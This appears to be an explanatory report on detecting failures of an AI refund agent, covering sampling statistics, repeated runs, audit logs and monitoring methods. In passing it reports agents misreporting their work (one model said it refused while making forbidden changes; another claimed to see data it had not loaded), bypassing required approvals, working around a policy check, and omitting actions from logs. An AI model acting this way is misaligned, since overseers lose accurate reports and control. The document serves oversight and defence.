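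Reviewers need to weight the results of a stratified sample to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose staff review 29 gift-card refunds and 29 others and find three errors, all in gift-card refunds. The raw rate is 3 in 58, or 5.2%. But gift-card refunds are only 5% of all refunds, so the estimated overall rate is 5% of 3/29, or about 0.5%. The PCAOB has auditors project the errors in each group separately and then add them up.

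Under the standard, auditors also examine an item individually when they can't justify the risk that a sample would miss it. For instance, the shop might review every refund above $300 and sample the rest.

### What a sample without errors shows

If a reviewer finds no errors in n random refunds, the true rate may still be above zero. The highest rate that is reasonably consistent with this result is the one at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

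(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, and the 3 is −ln(0.05), or 2.996, rounded up. After 60 reviews without an error, the shop can be 95% confident that at most 5% of refunds are wrong. PCAOB uses the same numbers in an example where the tolerable rate is 5%. Finding no deviations in 60 items may be acceptable, but finding two or more may not be.

For the shop, a limit of 5% would allow 100 wrong refunds a day, ten times as many as it has. The shop would need about 600 clean reviews to lower the limit to 0.5%.

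Refunds with missing records can make a sample look cleaner than it is, especially if the reviewer replaces them with easier ones to check. When auditors test whether a company follows its own procedures, the PCAOB says they should ordinarily count an item they can't examine as a deviation. This is stricter than Zhao's "undecidable", but the auditors are asking a different question. A missing approval record shows that the shop's record-keeping failed, even if somebody did approve the refund.

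### Running the same task many times

Before launching an agent, the shop can also test it repeatedly on the same request. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) tested nine language models this way on 20 simulated tasks in customer service and IT support, such as correcting a contract price or reassigning a set of support cases. Each model attempted most tasks eight times and some tasks 16 or 32 times.

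Every run started with a fresh copy of the same database. Afterwards, a program compared the full database with the original to find changes the task didn't allow. Khurdi defines damage as an irreversible change outside the task's scope. Deletions and sent messages count as irreversible because the agent's tools can't undo them. Actions that bypass a required approval also count, because restoring the record afterwards doesn't supply the approval. If an agent makes a permitted change incorrectly, the run counts as a failure but not as damage.

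In one task, the agent is asked to reopen an IT incident and move a change request forward. The change needs approval from an advisory board, but the database contains none, so the agent should reopen the incident and leave the change alone. DeepSeek-V3.2 caused damage in 4 of 32 runs (12.5%).

At that rate, a single run has an 87.5% chance of showing no damage, and it takes 23 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing any. The rate is also uncertain after 32 runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.5% to 29.0%. At the lower end, it would take about 85 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing damage.

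Eight runs provide even less evidence. DeepSeek caused no damage in eight attempts at each of 14 other tasks, but the confidence interval for each extends to 36.9%, so the true rate could be more than one in three. That interval is two-sided; the one-sided calculation behind the rule of three gives an upper limit of 31.2%. A task with a damage rate of 12.5% would show no damage in eight runs about a third of the time. Results from small samples can also vary widely. Another model, Qwen3-32B, caused damage on the approval task in 3 of 8 runs in a pilot and in 1 of 16 later, though differences in how the model was hosted may have contributed.

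No model caused damage in every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 of 16 runs. Khurdi concludes that a clean test run can't certify an agent. This follows for any fault that occurs only some of the time, but the study doesn't show how common such faults are in real work, because Khurdi designed most of the tasks to produce intermittent damage.

Some of the damage also seems milder than the definition suggests. The three models that had no part in developing the tests caused damage in 20 runs of the approval task. In 18 of those runs, they edited text such as the request's description or closing notes but left its status unchanged. These unrequested edits are still wrong, but they should be easier to reverse than a deletion.

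The task's own tests missed these edits because they checked only the incident and the status of the change request. All 32 DeepSeek runs passed, including the four that caused damage. Llama 3.3 70B's record was even more misleading, because in 12 of its 16 runs it made a forbidden change and said it had refused.

### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who relied on Llama's statements would have counted those 12 runs as safe refusals. *Hearsay* (2026) tested how much reviewers can learn from the harness's record of a run. Five harnesses carried out 14 tasks, and language models and people then answered questions about the runs. These readers could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten. But when the researchers altered the records, the best reader noticed only half of the changes, and the two readers that were best at naming faults couldn't tell what a harness had left out.

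Zhao proves that even a perfect reader can't tell from an agent's log alone whether the agent left an action out. Suppose the agent issues two approved refunds and a third without approval, and leaves the third out of its log. On another day, it issues only the two approved ones. The logs for both days are identical, so the log alone can't establish that every refund had approval. But a single refund in the payment ledger with no entry in a complete log of approvals is enough to disprove that claim.

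A hash chain makes later edits to a log detectable by storing a fingerprint of each entry in the next one, but it can't reveal an entry that the harness never wrote. Zhao cites an experiment from the *Hearsay* preprint in which a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

*Hearsay* examined 16 agent frameworks, and in all of them only the harness could write the record. The paper adds a second record of everything that passes between the harness and the model. The second record shows what the harness left out or made up, but the reviewer still needs the payment ledger to find a stuck refund.

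Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, list what an auditor has to establish: what the agent did, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. For a refund, a case file could contain these records:

| Record | Who writes it | What the reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's messages and photos | The shop's message system | What the customer asked for and why |
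| The order and the returned item | The order system and the warehouse | Whether the facts supported a refund |
| The returns policy in force that day | The shop's managers | Whether the rules allowed it |
| Every tool call, with its values, response and retries | The harness | What the agent tried to do |
| Any approval, with the amount and recipient | A separate approval system | Whether a person approved this refund |
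| The payment, with its reference number | The payment provider | Where the money went |

The file has to include failed attempts. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, changes the text and then receives a person's approval. If the file contains only the final email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way around the rule. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers also log the plans an agent rejected.

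One missing field can make a rule impossible to check, as Nian and colleagues prove for rules that software can test. Without the purchase date, for example, no number of logged tool calls can show whether a refund met the 30-day limit. An approval without an amount or a recipient is similarly weak evidence, since the agent could have changed either afterwards. Even a complete approval doesn't show that the person understood what they were approving.

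The records also need separate writers. GAO's manual warns against letting one person control several critical stages of a process. An agent that issues refunds, records its own approvals and writes the summary for the reviewer has that kind of control.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that nobody should label an action "verified" without stating who checked it, what evidence they used, how independent they were and when they stopped checking. For the $40 lamp, the label might read: "A member of staff compared the payment ledger with the warehouse record on 3 March and did not contact the customer."

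## Which failures does each method catch or miss?

Most results so far come from faults that researchers planted, so they show what a method can catch but not which failures arise on their own or who notices them. The best evidence on those two questions comes from Wu, who runs a personal assistant that reads saved notes and papers and sends digests over WhatsApp and Discord.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

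The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs and uses language models from eight providers. By June 2026 it had 4,286 software tests and 827 other checks, but Wu recorded 22 failures between 9 April and 2 June during which every automated indicator stayed normal. These failures went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. In about 70% of cases, a person found the problem by reading the assistant's output, for example because a digest looked shallow or a daily report never arrived.

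In the 13-hour failure, the agent finished a task and saved a note about it under a filename that the surrounding software happened to use as a control signal. From then on, the model answered every message with a code meaning that nothing needed attention. The software stripped out that code before delivery, so the user got no replies.

In another case, the assistant turned an error page into an industry analysis. A nightly job was looking for themes across about 290 notes:

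1. A note contained a broken character, which cut a request to the language model short.
2. The server rejected the request with an HTTP 400 error.
3. A logging function printed the error to the same output stream as the data, so the job stored the error text as if it came from the notes.
4. A second model call, whose task was to find connections in the stored text, invented a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models).
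5. The assistant sent this analysis to the user as a routine digest.

Wu broke the chain with one small change that sent error messages to a separate stream. A check for error text in the stored data would also have worked. But by the time the digest went out, it contained no error message for a monitor to find.

Wu later reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the existing checks could have prevented none of them, though they might have given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15, the failure involved something nobody had thought to check. Wu judges that the checks added afterwards would stop 13 of the 15 (87%) from happening again.

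The zero is not very surprising, because if a check had stopped a failure, there would have been no incident to study. The 87% is the operators' own assessment of their checks, and it includes incidents that the new checks only partly block.

The study covers one system on one computer, with an unusually attentive user. Wu classified the incidents together with Claude, which had also helped to build the system, write up the incidents and draft the paper. The study leaves out failures still unnoticed in June, so some may have lasted longer than 60 days.

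Public incident reports cover many more systems but leave out other information needed to compare methods. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent-related events. In 92 of them the system failed without an attacker, and 87 of those did real harm. The registry can't give a failure rate because near misses rarely become public and nobody counts the runs that went well. For 390 of the records, the sources also don't report how the safeguards performed. A comparison of methods therefore has to rely on experiments and on reasoning about what each method can detect.

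### Eight failures and six methods

The table assumes a basic version of each method. A judge reads the full transcript. The harness tests responses and can send extra queries. A read-back check compares the payment ledger with the agent's tool call, and reconciliation compares the ledger with the agent's log. A reviewer has the complete case file, and the refund is in the sample selected for review. The aggregate metrics come from the ledger and complaints.

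An asterisk marks a cell that rests at least partly on an experiment. The others are inferences from how the method works.

| Failure | Transcript reading | Response checks | Read-back | Reconciliation | Sampled review | Aggregate metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The server ignores a filter | Rarely* | Usually* | No | No | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Queued work never happens | No | No | Usually* | Yes | Yes | Slowly |
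| The customer is paid twice | Sometimes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Slowly |
| The wrong person gets the money | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Slowly |
| The refund breaks policy | Sometimes* | No | No | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| The server's answers are wrong but consistent | Rarely | Rarely* | No | No | Sometimes | Rarely |
| The agent pursues a badly chosen goal | Rarely | No | No | No | Sometimes | Sometimes |
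| Small harms add up | No | No | No | No | Rarely | Yes |

An ignored filter is hard to spot in a transcript because the wrong result looks normal. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, the judge flagged 82.4% of the faulty runs when it was also given the results of the harness's extra queries. "Usually" in the next column therefore applies to a harness that sends such queries or has a list of valid parameters. Read-back and reconciliation can't help because a search adds nothing to the ledger. If the bad search leads to a second refund, the log and the ledger will both list it, so they will still match.

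When work is queued, the response can be the same whether a refund arrives or gets stuck. The only measurement in that row comes from Bellibatlu and colleagues' checker, which detected five of seven tools that reported success but did nothing. The sample is small, and those tools never acted, whereas a queue may just be slow.

A transcript is much more useful when the agent has skipped a step. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents (2026)* describes a trip-booking agent that clicked through the site without taking the page snapshots it needed, then told the user it could see the reservation details. The study's judge could generally recognise when an agent claimed success but its tool calls showed it hadn't done the task.

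With double payments, the transcript may show a timeout and then a second request. That is a good reason to check the ledger, but it doesn't show whether the first request went through. The "Yes" under read-back is an inference, because Mansoor and colleagues measured how many duplicates their wrapper prevented, not how many a later check would find. They also note that, without idempotency keys, two nearly simultaneous retries can still produce a duplicate. The harness should therefore count refunds again after all retries have ended.

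Which method catches a payment to the wrong person depends on where the mistake happened. If the agent typed 1128 instead of 1182, reading the transcript can reveal the error because both numbers appear there, but comparing the log with the ledger misses it because the two agree. If the payment system sent the money to the wrong card, the transcript looks fine, but the comparison catches the error because the ledger doesn't match the log. A response check helps only if the response includes the actual recipient.

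The evidence on policy breaches is mixed. Mohammadi's judge caught every skipped eligibility check, while Advani's judges did poorly even with the full task specification. Mohammadi created the faults by deleting one step from a fixed script, so the gap was easy to see. A judge at the shop should find a missing eligibility check fairly reliably, but may not notice when the agent misreads the result. The policy gates that Reddy and colleagues tested aren't in the table because they act before the refund, but they are a better choice for any rule that software can test.

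Most of the methods fail when a server's wrong answers agree with each other. The count check caught only 2.8% of such faults. A reviewer can catch more of them by consulting another source, such as the original invoice.

The evidence for the last two rows is mostly anecdotes and arithmetic. If the shop tells its agent to maximise customer satisfaction, a judge with the same instruction may approve of overly generous refunds. A reviewer who checks refunds against the returns policy could object, and the shop could notice the change if it tracks the share of requests granted. A reviewer who sees a few of the $5 vouchers has no reason to object, so the shop can detect that problem only from the total.

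Giving the judge access to the ledger would combine transcript reading with read-back. This helps, but Shi and colleagues' judges averaged an F1 of only 72 out of 100 even with tools to inspect the environment. Ordinary code is cheaper to run and more predictable for a question such as whether order 1182 has exactly one $40 refund.

### What can be known before, during and after a run

A monitor that acts earlier usually has less evidence. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests methods at three stages, using the agent's configuration before a run, part of the transcript during it, and the whole transcript afterwards. Separating the stages makes it easier to tell whether a low score is due to a weak method or a record that doesn't contain the answer.

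Before a run, the methods checked 1,187 configurations for permissions the agent didn't need. The best language model had an F1 of 0.695 and a set of simple rules had 0.654, neither much better than the 0.601 from flagging every permission. This check would still have been worthwhile at PocketOS, where a token meant for managing web domains could also delete the database.

One of the six collections of configurations happened to always list the necessary permission first. A rule that kept the first permission and flagged the rest therefore got a perfect score on that collection without reading any of the permissions.

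The methods tried to predict failure during a run. On 376 coding runs, one method had an AUROC of 0.742 after the first quarter of the transcript and 0.804 at the end. The early score doesn't establish that the method gives a useful warning, because a flexible model that used only run size and event counts scored 0.794 after the first quarter on a similar measure. Failed runs in this collection tended to be shorter, and the test defines "a quarter" by the run's final length, so the size of the first quarter reveals how long the run will be. A live monitor wouldn't have that information.

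The 660 customer service runs are closer to the shop's refunds. No method reached an AUROC of 0.70 on them at any stage, and even with the finished transcript the best score was 0.665.

Reviewing 126 failed runs after they ended, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the step that caused the failure in 45% of them, compared with 12% for random guessing. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50% in a separate comparison. The models received at most 1,500 characters of each step, so some of their errors may be due to missing text.

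Even 45% may be optimistic for real diagnosis. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, argue that many reported scores are inflated because the step people label as decisive is usually the last one. When they used failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replaying the run, the scores of shortcuts that exploit this pattern fell to near chance. Some published systems kept an advantage on other data, so the result doesn't rule out useful diagnosis.

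Zhao and colleagues also planted faults in real transcripts, but decided not to count the results as evidence. In one set, a simple rule could find every fault from a trace the editing had left. The other set hadn't passed all their tests for realism. Other studies with planted faults could have the same problem, and few report testing for it.

### Delay, alarms, cost and cause

The next table applies the methods to the shop's 2,000 daily refunds. The numbers come from different experiments and from calculations about the invented shop, so they are only rough guides.

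| Method | Time to an alarm | False alarms | Main cost | What an alarm identifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript reading | Seconds or minutes after the conversation | Possibly dozens or hundreds a day | One or more model calls per refund | A conversation and perhaps a step |
| Response checks | Before the agent sees the result | About 28 a day or more with learned contracts | Extra queries and upkeep | The tool and the property that failed |
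| Read-back | Seconds, or up to the deadline for a missing refund | Mostly late refunds | Ledger access and written postconditions | The refund and the field that is wrong |
| Reconciliation | Usually overnight | Mostly late payments | A matching program and reliable reference numbers | The entry without a match |
| Sampled review | Days or weeks | Few, if reviewers are careful | About five minutes of staff time per refund | Often the cause |
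| Aggregate metrics | Less than a day to about a year | From several a year to one every few years | Little to run, but slow to investigate | The number that changed |

The number of alarms from transcript reading depends heavily on the judge. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement*, the judge with the extra query results flagged 13.9% of the correct runs. At that rate, it would flag about 277 correct refunds a day. The extra evidence improved the judge's recall, but staff would still get far too many alarms.

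Learned contracts did even worse on that study's count queries. They fired in 3.5% of faulty runs and 6.2% of fault-free ones, so an alarm was more likely when the answer was right. At those rates, the shop would get about 123 false alarms a day and one real alarm every three days. Learned contracts did much better on malformed values, so they can still be useful, but the shop would have to measure each contract on its own data.

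Naagarajan and Streif also found that precision stays low when failures are rare, and they suggest ranking runs for review. Ranking seems sensible for the shop because staff could read the 20 most suspicious conversations each day. Their workload would be fixed in advance, and they would not have to assume the other 1,980 were safe.

Methods that read the same transcript differ just as much in the time and computation they need. Advani's text classifier took about a millisecond per run, about 3,300 times faster than a judge. Kaynar and colleagues' monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps. A judge that reads every refund could therefore add noticeably to the agent's running costs, while the classifier would add almost nothing once someone had labelled the training data.

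The main effort in read-back is writing the postconditions. This is a small job for one action, such as issuing a refund, but an agent with 200 tools would need many more conditions. Its developers might reasonably begin with the tools that move money, delete data or send messages.

An alarm can identify a failure precisely without revealing its cause. A missing ledger entry shows exactly which refund failed, but not whether a queue crashed or the bank rejected the payment. Wu had a related problem when a digest failed two days in a row with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". A backup model provider's free quota had run out, but each program that passed the error along dropped part of the explanation. Keeping the original error message would have made the cause much easier to find.

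### Why delay matters most for irreversible actions

A delay lets more actions go wrong before anyone fixes the fault, and it may become too late to undo the earlier ones.

A one-day delay is mostly an inconvenience if the shop can recover its money by asking the payment provider to reverse the double payments. After a year, some customers may have closed their accounts.

A deletion or a sent message can do all its damage at once. Reading back the database after the PocketOS deletion would have confirmed within seconds that the data was gone, but would not have prevented the loss. A check before the deletion would have been much more useful than a faster check afterwards. For the same reason, emails need a check before they are sent, in case they contain another customer's details.

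Software can also delay an irreversible action to leave time to cancel it. Railway now waits 48 hours before it completes a deletion, which gives an overnight check, but not a monthly review, time to find a mistake. The shop could hold refunds above $300 for a day. The hold would help only if someone or something checked those refunds during that day, and honest customers would wait longer for their money.

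The agent may also act on its mistake before the alarm arrives. The booking agent that claimed to see a reservation went on to create two real calendar events with flight times and a "confirmed" status. Cancelling the events is easy, but a traveller who relied on them might have missed a trip. At the shop, a false report that a refund has arrived could lead another program to close the customer's complaint. The harness should wait for the read-back result before it allows any action that depends on the refund.

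### Blind spots that methods share

Adding more methods helps much less if they miss the same failures. Suppose that two checks each miss 20% of the wrong refunds. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But suppose that 15% of wrong refunds are invisible to both, for example because both checks use the same incorrect policy. Each check then misses another 5% on its own. If those remaining misses are independent, the two checks together miss:

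0.15 + 0.85 × (0.05 / 0.85)² ≈ 0.153

So the pair misses about 15% of the wrong refunds instead of 4%, although each check has the same recall as before.

#### The same mistaken specification

The consultancy Thoughtworks describes such a case at a healthcare analytics company. A clinical reviewer asked an agent for hospital readmission rates since January 2024 among patients with congestive heart failure who were members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US health insurance programme for older people. The agent wrote a valid database query and returned a plausible number, but the reviewer found that the query included people with original Medicare, used an outdated list of diagnosis codes and counted data from a year too early.

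The company's end-to-end evaluation had missed all three because the query ran and the answer looked reasonable. According to Thoughtworks, the shared definitions the agent relied on were out of date and didn't distinguish properly between the two kinds of Medicare. A second query based on those definitions could have produced the same number and seemed to confirm it.

This account comes from a consultancy that is using a client project to promote its own approach to reliability. The consultancy doesn't name the client or report how often such errors occurred. Still, the mechanism is plausible and isn't specific to health care. If the shop shortens its returns period from 60 days to 30 but updates neither the agent's instructions nor the policy gate, the agent and the gate will both accept a refund after 45 days, and so will a reviewer using the old checklist.

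Wu found the same problem in software tests. One function failed for five days because it looked for a file in three places, while the live system stored it in a fourth. The tests passed because their author had made the same wrong assumption when setting up the test files.

#### The same data source

Two checks can have different code and still depend on the same faulty record. If the order database lists a price of $60 for a lamp that cost $40, the agent will refund $60, and a policy gate that reads the same database will allow it. The read-back check will also pass, because it looks for a $60 refund and finds one. Comparing the refund with the customer's original card payment could catch the error, because the payment record doesn't come from the order database.

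A monitor can also miss a failure because it lacks access. In the 60-day failure, macOS was blocking Wu's backups to an external drive. It also blocked the programs used to investigate, so they returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal. A monitor needs to distinguish a check that found nothing from one that was blocked. At the shop, a failed ledger query should produce "unknown", never "no problems found".

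#### Metrics from the agent's own log

A success rate based on the agent's log is no more reliable than a refund total based on it. A complaint rate can have the same problem if the agent also decides which complaints to record. The shop could instead count complaints in its incoming messages before the agent reads them.

One of Wu's weekly jobs kept a false record of this kind. When its call to a language model failed, the job sent leftover headings instead of a review but wrote in its status file that the model had worked. A chart based on that file would have shown no failures, and the output looked plausible enough that nobody noticed the problem for weeks.

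A broken check can also give false reassurance. Wu found that 67 checks had been running empty code for months and passing every time. Wu discovered this by deliberately causing a fault that a new check should have caught, and seeing no alarm. When a check never raises an alarm, there may be no faults or the check may not work, and planting a fault is a simple way to find out which.

### A combination for the refund agent

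Suppose that the shop's ten wrong refunds on one day have these causes:

| What went wrong | Refunds | What should stop or find it first |
|---|---|---|
| The customer bought the item too long ago | 2 | Policy gate |
| The agent entered another customer's order number | 1 | Policy gate, if that order has no returned item |
| The agent searched for the wrong status and missed an earlier refund | 1 | Policy gate that reads the ledger |
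| The reply got lost and the agent tried again | 2 | Idempotency key, or read-back |
| The refund got stuck in a queue | 2 | Read-back |
| The payment system used the wrong card | 1 | Read-back |
| The customer broke the lamp and said it arrived damaged | 1 | Sampled review |

In the best case, the shop stops or finds nine of the ten failures within about an hour. This estimate is based on what each method can observe, not on measurements, and errors in the gate or the ledger would lower the number.

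The gate comes first because it can prevent the loss. It should check the purchase date, the returned item, the amount and any earlier refunds against the original records, not the agent's summary. If the gate can't reach those records, a small refund could wait for an automatic retry and a large one could go to a staff member.

The harness should also check the searches that lead up to a refund. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement* suggests a useful rule for when to block a result. It estimates a check's false-alarm rate as 1/(n + 2) after the check has held on all n correct examples tested. When a check fails, the harness withholds the result only if this estimate is at most 1%, and otherwise gives a warning. Exact checks, such as the count identity, always meet this threshold because the method assigns them a rate of zero.

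A learned contract would need 98 correct examples to qualify. But an actual false-alarm rate of 1% would still block about 20 correct refunds a day, so the shop should be stricter. With 2,000 examples, the estimated rate falls to about 0.05%, or one correct refund blocked a day. The examples also need to be varied, because 2,000 refunds from an ordinary week won't show what happens during the Christmas sales.

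Each request needs an idempotency key to prevent most double payments, and each refund needs a read-back check even after a success response. Until the ledger confirms the refund, the agent should tell the customer that the shop has requested it, not that the money has arrived.

Overnight reconciliation is still worthwhile because it catches failures that read-back misses, such as payments the agent never logged, returns nobody refunded and refunds the bank later rejected.

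The dishonest claim about the lamp passes all of these checks because the records agree and the rules allow the refund. If staff review 20 of the 2,000 refunds at random, they have a 1% chance of picking it. If 100 of the day's refunds are for items reported as broken on arrival, reviewing 20 of those raises the chance to 20%. The shop could divide its reviews between random refunds, claims of damage and the conversations that a text classifier ranks as most suspicious. The random reviews matter because the other two kinds can only find errors that somebody already suspects or that a model has learned to recognise.

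Aggregate metrics catch failures that a reviewer of single cases is likely to miss. The shop should track the amount paid per returned item, the share of requests granted, voucher spending and complaints, all from records that the agent doesn't write.

When a reviewer at the shop finds a new kind of error, such as an incorrect euro refund, then besides getting that refund fixed, they should have someone search earlier euro refunds and add a check for new ones. Wu once repaired a missing line of code in one program, and two days later an automated tool made the same mistake in eight others. Wu reports no repeats after turning a lesson into an automatic search of the whole codebase. If an outdated rule caused the refund error, the rule needs correcting in the agent's instructions, the gate and the reviewers' checklist. Thoughtworks recommends giving each such rule a named owner and rerunning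 its tests whenever the rule changes.

When the shop tests its checks with planted faults, it should also confirm that the alarms reach a person. During a nine-hour outage of Wu's system, three separate alarms failed. A quiet-hours setting silenced one of them, even on the emergency channel. If the shop's refund agent and its alarms use the same messaging service, the shop should also test the alarms with that service switched off.
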